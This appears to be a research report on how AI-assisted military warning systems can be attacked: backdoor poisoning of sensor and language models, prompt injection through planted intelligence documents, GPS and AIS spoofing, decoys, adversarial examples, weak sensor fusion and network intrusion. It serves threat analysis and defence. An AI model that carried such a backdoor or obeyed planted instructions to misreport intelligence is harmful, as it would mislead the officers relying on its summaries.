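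The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early experiments that used a white patch in the corner of a satellite picture as the trigger. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a far less visible trigger for radar images of ships and military vehicles. The trigger outperformed five earlier attacks on six types of neural network. It is a pattern of pixels, so an attacker would have to alter the digital image itself.

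These experiments show that infrared and radar models can learn backdoors, but none involved a missile launch. A satellite 36,000 kilometers away could not detect a patch or a small reflector, so the trigger would have to be part of the heat signal it measures, which is much harder to arrange.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker can poison a language model without controlling a fixed percentage of its training data. Researchers had assumed that the percentage was fixed, which would protect large models because they learn from so much text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store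 what a model has learned.

Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size trained with 250 of these documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the attack had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents.

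The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complex one might require more poisoned data. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, but it did find that further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor. The models were also much smaller than today's best, though larger models may not be more resistant. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

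The rule about absolute numbers does not cover every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack where the percentage mattered, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Defenders therefore cannot rely on a safe number or a safe percentage of poisoned examples.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even activate a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts that did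 not mention Michael. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The researchers found the same effect in a small image classifier that read handwritten digits. A white patch made it misread 9.8 percent of digits of types that had never been poisoned. After they added 9,000 clean digits, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

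Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all share both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name). The model has no way to tell which one goes with German, and tends to connect it with the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not the cause, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified model, the share of the behavior that carries over is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

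Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the behavior with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 percent, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3 percent.

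If an agency inspects a supplier's recordings by training a test model on them alone, it could miss a backdoor that appears only once it mixes them with its own clean recordings of the same kind. Inspectors would need to test the supplier's recordings in the mixture the final model will use. So far the evidence comes from the digit classifier and from two small language models fine-tuned on data that the researchers built for the purpose.

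### Ways into a classified system

A model on a classified network may still have been trained on public data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program, warns that poisoning web-scale training data is increasingly practical. The data is spread across many sites, some of which disappear, and an attacker who takes over one of them can change what later users download.

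Many developers also start from a pretrained model that someone else built. Liezenga and colleagues write that this practice is spreading to military systems because building them without pretrained models or open data is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. An attacker can release a compromised model directly, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an image-model backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a check when the model arrives might miss it.

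A shared pretrained model could also undermine dual phenomenology, because one backdoor might affect the software for both the infrared satellites and the ground radars.

Suppliers can also threaten secrecy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) that the provider of an open language model can plant a backdoor that later reveals the private data a customer used for fine-tuning. To exploit it, the provider would need to query the customer's model, which a closed network should prevent.

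Contractors and insiders can reach data that outsiders cannot. In the short-range radar experiment, Bi and colleagues assumed an attacker who only contributes recordings and never breaks into the operator's computers. A contractor who collects or labels data has that kind of access. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning through the public web.

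### Behavior staged for the sensors

An enemy can also influence secret recordings without gaining access to them, because the sensors record the enemy's own forces. If the model is retrained on those recordings, the enemy's missile tests, troop movements and radio traffic become training data.

Suppose missile units leave their bases before 90% of attacks but in only 1% of quiet weeks. A departure is then 90 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week. If the enemy stages departures so that they occur in 30% of quiet weeks, this likelihood ratio falls to 3. A model retrained on the new data would correctly learn that departures are now weak evidence of an attack, and the enemy could prepare a real one with less risk of detection. A search for tampered data would find nothing, because every record and label would be true.

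This kind of deception has also worked on human analysts. Egypt repeatedly mobilized and exercised its forces in 1973 before attacking Israel that October, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise.

Planting a backdoor by staging events would be much harder. In most of the sensor experiments above, the attacker deliberately mislabeled the data, but the target's own analysts would label staged events. Some attacks work with correct labels by making subtle changes to the data. These usually require good knowledge of the model, and an enemy would also have to produce the changes with real missiles or vehicles.

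### How far secrecy and vetting help

A defense official could reasonably object that these experiments assume an attacker with too much access and knowledge. Warning data are secret, the people who handle them have security clearances, and an outsider does not know which model the data will train. Tests by Liezenga and colleagues support part of this argument. The attack's success varied so erratically with patch size and the amount of poisoned data that an attacker would need trial and error, which a closed system makes difficult. The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the right sensor at the right moment, perhaps years after poisoning the data.

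The argument is strong against an outsider who can only alter data, but much weaker against the supplier of a pretrained model, who can control the whole training process and test the backdoor before delivery. It also depends on vetting, which can fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with access to some of the agency's most sensitive cases, spied for Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994.

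No one is publicly known to have poisoned a missile-warning system in service. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, argues that compromised intelligence and surveillance software could give nuclear decision-makers a false impression of an imminent threat, but cites no example. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because it is unclear how much machine learning these systems use, a backdoor would stay hidden until someone used it, and a government that found one would probably keep it secret.

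A nuclear-armed enemy planning a first strike would want to hide its missiles, but would rarely want to cause a false alarm that might bring a nuclear attack on itself. A third party might want to cause a false alarm if it hoped to provoke a war between two others.

### Searching for backdoors

Defenders can scan the training data, examine the finished model or check each input as it arrives. AutoDetect, the TNO team's method, scans the training data with a network that has learned to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs. It flags any image with an area that the network rebuilds badly. On the military pictures, it rated a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94 percent of the time.

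Inspectors would still have many images to review. If 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned and inspectors accept false flags on 5 percent of the clean ones, they will review about 500 clean images to find about 70 poisoned ones, and will miss the other 30. This estimate assumes that the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width. The thermal detector learned its backdoor about half the time when 1 percent of its data was poisoned, so missing 30 images could matter. AutoDetect looks for visible patches, so it also offers no protection against staged behavior.

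Methods that examine the finished model have worked poorly on object detectors. A standard method that searches for hidden triggers did not find the one Yin and colleagues had planted. Removing parts of the network cut the attack's success rate to 63 percent, but accuracy at recognizing people fell from 78 to 26 percent, which would make the model useless for warning.

### Why language models follow planted text

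The Pentagon's planned fusion engine is supposed to take in intelligence reports, and the US military has already used the language model Claude with Maven. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the report it has to process as one sequence of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to give priority to the operator, which makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Words in the report can still act as instructions, and planting such words in a document is called prompt injection.

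Databases can avoid a similar problem by receiving commands separately from data, so that they never run the data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent separation and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

An enemy could place text in a web page, an email it expects others to intercept, or a document it lets them capture. The text might be an instruction for any AI reading it to describe troop movements as routine. An analyst who read the instruction would find it very suspicious, but one who saw only the model's summary would not know it was there.

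Unlike ordinary disinformation, a planted instruction can work without being believable, and it can change how the model treats true reports from other sources. If the model reads a satellite report, a radio intercept and a planted document together, the document could lead it to play down the other two.

### How often injection works

Most public measurements come from office assistants and software agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that handled email, banking and travel bookings while reading text an attacker had planted. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases, and adding a separate program to detect planted text cut this to 8 percent.

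An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reports that a single attempt succeeded about 5 percent of the time in a test built by the security company Gray Swan. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time, and with 100 attempts, 63 percent of the time. An intelligence service reads huge numbers of documents, so an enemy could plant many versions of an attack.

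Low success rates can also reflect weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defenses had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

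All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist planted text better. The tests also measured whether an agent took a forbidden action, which is weak evidence of how often planted text would distort an intelligence summary. An enemy would not see the results of its attempts on a classified network, but could practice on a public version of the same model.

A stronger defense limits what planted text can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan or use tools. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the *AgentDojo* tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. But Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL cannot stop a document from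 making the model summarize it falsely, so an intelligence analyst who relies on the summaries could still be misled.

An agency could have the model read each report in a separate session and fill in a fixed form. Text planted in a report would then corrupt only the entry for that report. But the model could no longer compare the full text of different reports, which is a major reason to use it.

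An attacker could also combine poisoning with planted text. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was the name Michael. A backdoored model could respond to an ordinary name or phrase in an intelligence report, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss the trigger because it isn't an instruction.

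## Spoofed signals, decoys and altered images

An enemy who cannot access a warning system's computers, training data or documents can still interfere with its sensors, which take in whatever radio waves, light or heat reaches them. Jamming drowns out the real signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A decoy is a real object that resembles a target. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, often with little visible change.

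Such deceptions are hard to make perfect. A false signal usually conflicts with something else, such as the laws of motion, a second sensor's readings or what the same sensor recorded a minute earlier. Engineers use consistency checks to find these conflicts.

| Method | What the sensor measures | What the attacker changes | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A faint radio signal | Adds noise until the receiver loses the signal | Do many receivers in one area fail together? |
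| False navigation signals | Arrival times of satellite signals | The times, and so the computed position and clock | Do radar, landmarks or an independent clock agree? |
| False ship reports | The position that a ship broadcasts | The position, or the existence of the ship | Does radar or a lookout find a ship there? |
| False radar returns | Delay, direction and frequency of an echo | Sends back a misleading echo | Does a second radar put the object in the same place? |
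| Physical decoys | Shape, heat or radar reflection | Sets out a cheap imitation | Does it move, heat up and transmit like the real thing? |
| Adversarial examples | An image, which a model then classifies | The object's surface, or the digital image | Does a different model, angle or sensor give the same answer? |

### Jamming and false positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are very weak at the ground and a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Civilian signals usually carry no encryption or proof of origin. Jamming typically makes a receiver lose its position, which the user notices, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps showing a position that is wrong.

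In November 2026, jamming disrupted 140 flights over Britain and the North Sea, according to Militarnyi's *GPS Jamming Linked to a Russian Ship Disrupted 140 Flights* (2026). The headline links the jamming to a Russian ship, but the researchers stressed that their data could not reliably show who was responsible. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports similar uncertainty about interference over Stockholm. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic Sea that had switched off its tracker, and both could be right. A Finnair flight approaching Kuopio, in Finland, had to climb away and land from another direction but still arrived on time.

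These cases show a danger in NORAD's crisis rule, under which the loss of a sensor could count as a sign of attack. Jamming is usually deliberate, but it has become common in northern Europe without any attack following, so losing a signal to jamming is weak evidence that missiles are coming.

In March 2026, soon after the war in Iran began, interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Windward, a ship-tracking analysis company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours. Some ships' reported positions were at airports and a nuclear power plant. In May, about 120 ships appeared to be inland near Abu Dhabi, traveling at nearly 50 knots without changing location, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go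 Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). False positions like these are a sign of spoofing, although Windward and Insurance Journal both call the interference jamming.

A false position can spread from one ship to others. Large ships must broadcast their position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes it from the ship's own GPS receiver. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that an experienced crew will quickly notice that its own position is wrong. The greater danger is that the crew cannot tell where the other ships are. The strait is 21 miles wide, and 130 to 150 ships normally cross it each day. One false signal can corrupt both the captain's own position and the positions of nearby ships, even though they look like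 separate information.

An attacker can also invent AIS reports without interfering with GPS. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) warns that attackers near Hormuz have placed fake ships close to a real ship's course to make it turn or change speed. It tells crews to prioritize radar and what they can see. Analysts ashore cannot see the ships for themselves, and gCaptain reports that the spoofing has also distorted the data that maritime intelligence firms use. A military fusion center that took in the same commercial data would have the same problem.

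### Finding false tracks among 367,000 ships

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough public test of consistency checks in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They analyzed AIS reports from more than 367,000 ships between November 2024 and February 2025. They had no independent record of where the ships were, so they looked for movement no ship could make. A report failed if it put a ship on land, gave it a speed above 60 knots, or placed it more than 5 kilometers from the position predicted from its earlier course and speed.

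The team counted an episode only if at least 70 percent of a ship's reports over 30 minutes failed. It then looked for different ships with the same kind of false movement at the same place and time, because a broken transmitter or a captain hiding a smuggling trip normally affects one ship, while a powerful false signal affects every receiver in range.

The team found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, less than 1 percent of the total. These formed 31 hotspots, of which at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing and 13 matched incidents others had documented. The method produced few apparent false alarms. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it typically flagged fewer than one ship in 1,000.

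One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its navigation system received false signals. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks. The same pattern had appeared there in January, so anyone running these checks could have warned crews months earlier. The team also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war.

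The count of affected ships depends heavily on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico hotspot, the strict rule flagged 13 ships in the worst month, but counting every ship with even one impossible report gives 1,196. The true number could be anywhere between the two.

These checks work best against crude spoofing. If a false signal shifted a ship's reported position by one meter per second, the error would grow by only 180 meters between reports three minutes apart, far below the 5-kilometer limit, but after an hour the reported position would be off by 3.6 kilometers. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss interference that stays within plausible limits and call their results a lower bound. A comparison with radar could expose the slow drift because it would check the ship's actual position as well as its apparent movement.

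### False echoes and decoys

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond and must cover the distance twice, so a delay of 100 microseconds makes an object appear 15 kilometers farther away. The echo's frequency also shifts with the object's speed toward or away from the radar. If the measured distance shrinks by a kilometer every second but the frequency indicates a stationary object, the echo is probably false.

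A skilled attacker would make the delay and the frequency agree. Deceiving two radars in different places is harder, because the false distances and directions have to meet at a single point that moves along a believable path.

Objects can also produce misleading echoes. On the night before the Normandy landings in June 1944, British aircraft dropped strips of metal foil in a moving pattern that looked on German radar like ships approaching other parts of the French coast. The echoes were genuine reflections of the radar's own signal, but a German patrol boat or aircraft could have exposed the trick by going to look.

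The war in Ukraine has shown that decoys still work against modern sensors. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to exaggerate it. Russia has used decoys to overload Ukrainian air defenses. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half the drones Russia was sending against Ukraine were unarmed. Radar crews could correctly detect such a drone and still mistake it for an armed one.

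A thermal camera can expose a wooden decoy launcher because the decoy has no warm engine. Some manufacturers sell decoys that also imitate heat or radar reflections, so watching the site over time may be a better test. Real launchers leave tracks, need fuel and receive visits from their crews. An operator who must strike before the launcher moves may not have time to watch for these signs.

Long-range missiles can carry decoys too. A 2000 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explained that a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space, because there is no air to slow the balloon. They separate only near the end of the flight, when they reenter the atmosphere. Such decoys matter most for missile defense, because defenders may waste interceptors on them. They cannot create a false alarm without a real launch,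 but they could make a small attack look larger to an officer counting objects on a radar screen.

### Adversarial examples

A decoy can fool a person as well as a machine, but an adversarial example exploits the way a particular kind of software works. In a simplified image model, each pixel has a weight, and the model multiplies the pixel's brightness by that weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one. If each pixel changes by a small amount ε, the score changes by

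ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of about 0.02, changing every pixel's brightness by 1 percent moves the score by 2 when the changes all push it the same way. Random noise of the same strength would move it by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore cope well with noisy images and still fail on an image that looks almost unchanged. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Real neural networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly over small changes.

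An attacker without access to the data can't change a digital image and has to alter the scene instead, and the alteration must still work when the distance, angle and light change. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues placed printed patterns on and around cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made the software significantly worse at detecting the cars. But a satellite camera with 30-centimeter pixels would record a two-meter square as only about 45 pixels, which leaves little room for a subtle pattern.

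A crude change to an object's appearance may be enough to fool an image-recognition model. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tires laid on the wings of parked Russian aircraft made the aircraft hard for many models to identify as planes. A person would recognize them at once. Other observers thought the tires were meant to protect the aircraft from drones, and both explanations could be true.

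### The Syrian false alarm of April 2018

Syrian air defenses fired several missiles before dawn on April 17, 2018, although no attack was under way. Three days earlier, the United States, Britain and France had struck targets they linked to Syrian chemical weapons. The first media reports said six missiles had been aimed at the Shayrat air base and that air defenses had shot down most of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). They also described a second strike on a base near Damascus.

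Hours later a military source told the state news agency that a false alarm about an intrusion into Syrian airspace had set off the sirens and the missiles. The source said there had been "no external attack on Syria," according to DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018). The Pentagon denied any American military activity in the area. Israel's silence is not evidence either way, because it rarely acknowledges its strikes in Syria.

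The cause of the false alarm is disputed. A commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that Israel and the United States had carried out "a joint electronic attack" on the Syrian radar system. Middle East Eye's *False alarm set off Syrian air defences* reports this claim and the commander's statement that Russian experts had dealt with the problem.

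False radar returns could have caused such an alarm, but so could a faulty radar or a nervous crew that misread a real object. The public record fits all three explanations about equally well. The commander's account also spared the Syrian crews and their equipment from blame. Without radar recordings, an electronic attack is possible but unproven.

There were also reports of successful interceptions, although there was nothing to intercept. Witnesses may have mistaken the launch and explosion of Syria's own missiles for an attack. If so, the response to the false alarm produced what looked like independent confirmation of an attack.

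### How well fusion protects cars

A second type of sensor should expose many of these tricks, since an invented ship returns no radar echo and a painted pattern does not change an object's heat. Most public research testing this idea concerns self-driving cars, which combine cameras, radar and lidar.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) reviews 48 papers on attacks against the software that cars use to detect objects around them. The 48 came from 124 candidates published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven covered attacks on systems that combine sensors, and only four of those involved manipulating more than one sensor. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests.

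Khan and colleagues write that only 16 of the 48 papers offered defenses designed for several sensors, but their table suggests that these papers merely proposed fusion as a defense, mostly after demonstrating an attack on a single sensor. The review says that such proposals often came without evidence that fusion would stop the attack. The figure therefore shows how little researchers have tested fusion as a defense, and can't be used to estimate how often fusion fails.

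In a demonstration that is also part of the review, Khan and colleagues inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and matching false points into the lidar data. The software, PointPillars, reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. But they show only one scene and used no real lasers, which an attacker would have to aim from within about 10 to 100 meters. They also describe PointPillars as a fusion model in one place and as a lidar-only method in another. If it used only lidar, the false lidar points alone could have caused the false detection.

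Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, published in October as *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They fed recorded driving data to five models that combine cameras with radar, altering one sensor at a time. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. The eight camera attacks blurred or distorted the image. The three radar attacks falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones. The table gives the change from each model's normal performance, calculated from the published scores.

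| Model | Measure | Mild camera blur | Strong camera blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection score | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

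Intact radar data did little to protect these models from blurred camera images. Even mild blur more than tripled the worst model's distance error, although the error of the model best at estimating distance rose by less than half. The models barely reacted to radar attacks, which is good when the radar data is false but also means they made little use of it when it was accurate.

The comparison is limited because there is no common scale for judging whether a strong blur is a harsher attack than removing 70 percent of radar points. All five models used both sensors, so the results do not show whether a camera-only model would have done even worse. Zhou and colleagues also used fairly simple attacks and did not test one that deceives both sensors at once.

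### Why a fused estimate can follow the deceived sensor

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the models' design. As in the vehicle studies described earlier, the models rely more on the sensor with the more detailed data, here the camera. The object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a truck, the software may discard the radar points that would have revealed it. The models also learn how much weight to give each radar point, and can rely on the camera when that weight is low.

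The same thing can happen in a system with no machine learning. Standard fusion gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller stated error:

fused position = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two position estimates, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. Suppose a ship's GPS is normally accurate to 10 meters, and an estimate based on its compass and speed is accurate to 100 meters. GPS then gets 99 percent of the weight. If a false signal moves the GPS position by a kilometer, the fused position moves by 990 meters, because the formula still uses the accuracy that GPS has when nobody is interfering with it.

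A consistency check would catch this sudden jump because the two estimates would differ by about ten times the usual amount. But the computer still has to identify which sensor is wrong. If it defaults to the one that is normally more accurate, it will reject the sensor that wasn't spoofed.

In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues tested how self-driving cars locate themselves by adding simulated GPS spoofing to recordings of real drives. When the car's other sensors were briefly uncertain, the false GPS signal could take over the car's combined position estimate, and the software then rejected the other sensors as faulty. With the attack settings that worked best, more than 90 percent of attempts moved the estimate far enough to send the car off the road or into oncoming traffic.

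Showing each sensor's estimate separately would at least let an operator notice the disagreement. A third sensor may help the operator judge which one to trust, if it is independent of the other two.

### From roads to missile warning

The specific attacks on cars mostly would not work on missile-warning satellites. By the standard formula for telescope resolution, a half-meter infrared telescope on a satellite 36,000 kilometers up cannot make out details smaller than about 240 meters, so a missile appears as a bright point that moves and changes over a few minutes. A false signal would need to be as hot as a rocket and move like one, and the surest way to produce it would be to launch a real rocket.

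Blinding a satellite is more plausible. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union temporarily overwhelmed sensors on American warning satellites, and some officials suspected a laser attack. The Pentagon concluded that the source was fires along gas pipelines. Such a fire does not look like a launch, because it burns for hours and a rocket engine burns for only minutes, but a sensor overwhelmed by it may be unable to detect a real launch nearby.

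Missile warning systems can also check tracks for consistency more strictly than a car can. Pedestrians and cars can stop or turn at any moment, but once a ballistic missile's engines shut down, gravity largely determines its path. To be convincing, a false radar track must follow a physically plausible path on every radar that could detect it. The check is weaker against hypersonic gliders, which can maneuver, and it does not expose decoys released by a real missile, because they follow the missile's path.

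Interference with satellite navigation could also affect warning sensors indirectly, through their clocks. The Radionavigation Laboratory notes that on ships, GPS also sets clocks and helps synchronize radar equipment. If several warning sensors took their time from one spoofed source, clock errors could stop their tracks from matching. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones but can still be jammed. Important sites usually have accurate clocks of their own.

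The attackers also differ. A government can put transmitters on ships, aircraft or satellites, spend years studying an opponent's radars, and rehearse against copies of them. But it may get only one chance to deceive the real system, and it cannot easily know beforehand whether the trick will work.

The vehicle studies are most useful as a warning about design. Ground radars can detect a missile without a satellite, but fusion software could make the use of radar data depend on satellite data. If the software used infrared detections to decide which radar tracks to keep, as the car models use the camera to select radar points, an attacker who blinded the satellite could also cause the software to discard radar tracks of a real missile.

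Requiring two sensors to agree makes it harder to fake an attack but easier to keep a real one from being confirmed. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of deceiving the satellite and a 20 percent chance of deceiving the radar, whether to fake a missile or to hide one, and that the two chances are independent. The attacker then has a 10 percent chance of faking an attack, which requires deceiving both sensors, and a 60 percent chance of preventing confirmation of a real one, which requires deceiving at least one.

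The rule therefore protects well against a third party that wants to provoke a war with a false alarm, but much less well against an enemy that wants to hide a first strike. That enemy would probably not suppress the warning completely, since American officers can report medium or high confidence before the radars detect anything. But it might only need to keep them waiting for confirmation until the missiles arrived.

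## Cyber intrusion and falsified sensor reports

An intruder inside a warning network can change sensor reports on their way to the fusion center, even when the sensors measure correctly. If satellite and radar reports pass through the same computer, one break-in could alter both, whereas a spoofer outside the network would have to fool each sensor separately.

### Blinding, falsifying and stealing

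Security engineers sort cyberattacks by what they damage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gives the usual three categories. Attacks on availability cut off a system's data, attacks on integrity change or delete it, and attacks on confidentiality steal it.

Falsified data are usually the most dangerous for warning, because officers may act on them. Officers who see a blank screen know they have lost a sensor and can telephone the site, but a falsified screen looks normal, whether the intruder has added missiles or erased them. Blinding a sensor is more dangerous in a crisis if officers follow a rule like NORAD's, under which they could treat the loss as a sign of attack.

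Stealing data does the least immediate harm, but it can help an intruder falsify reports later. An intruder who has recorded data from a quiet night can replay it in place of live data, and one who knows the alarm thresholds can keep falsified readings below them. A defender who discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether they are spying or preparing for sabotage, because both require similar access.

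Even the suspicion of an intruder makes true reports less credible. In the earlier example, two independent alarms implied a 50 percent chance of attack. Suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance, on any occasion when no attack is under way, that an intruder is faking both alarms. Faked pairs of alarms would then be ten times as common as accidental ones, and the chance of attack after two alarms would fall to about 8 percent. An enemy planning a real strike could therefore benefit from letting the defender discover an intruder.

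No one has publicly documented an intrusion that falsified missile-warning data. The best-known claim about air defense concerns an Israeli airstrike in September 2007, which destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria without being stopped. Aviation Week reported later that year that Israel had both jammed and penetrated Syria's air-defense network. Neither government has confirmed the report.

### Ways into a closed network

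Keeping a warning network off the public internet does not isolate it completely, because outsiders still supply its parts and technicians still service it. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, including the US Energy Department, which said the code had reached only its business networks and had not affected essential nuclear weapons work.

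The National Nuclear Security Administration builds and maintains American warheads. GAO found gaps in how the agency and its contractors oversaw subcontractors' cybersecurity, which left little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that the agency had fully adopted four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems.

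The agency does not run the warning network, so these findings are only indirect evidence about it. Officials also told GAO that current warheads contain little vulnerable information technology because they are old, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. Old warning computers may get some of the same protection from their age, and modernizing them would remove it.

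Attackers can also get in through maintenance links. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the engineering computer used to program the plant's emergency-shutdown controllers. They could reprogram the controllers because someone had left a physical key switch in the programming position. The attack was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Shared networks let an intruder start with a poorly protected system and move to a more important one. GAO found that weapon systems were more networked than ever, and that many relied on commercial and open-source software and inherited its flaws.

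An AI-based warning system would add a server to run the model. An intruder who gained access to it could change the alarm threshold, replace the model with one that contains a backdoor, or alter the score the server sends out. Every command post would then receive the same wrong score, even though the sensors and communication lines were working. The faulty chip of 1980 also corrupted data after fusion, but it produced random numbers, whereas an intruder would choose believable ones.

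### What official tests have found

GAO reviewed Pentagon security tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Using fairly simple tools, testers took control of systems and worked largely undetected, partly because passwords were badly managed and communications were unencrypted. In one test, a two-person team gained access within an hour and full control within a day. Another system still had 19 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

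Program officials dismissed some of these results as unrealistic. GAO did not name the systems, and their developers may have fixed some flaws before the military began using them. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every program and its tests left out some kinds of attack.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, wrote in its fiscal 2022 review that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached defense networks. The next year, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions in tests. Such attacks can reach systems that are not connected to the internet.

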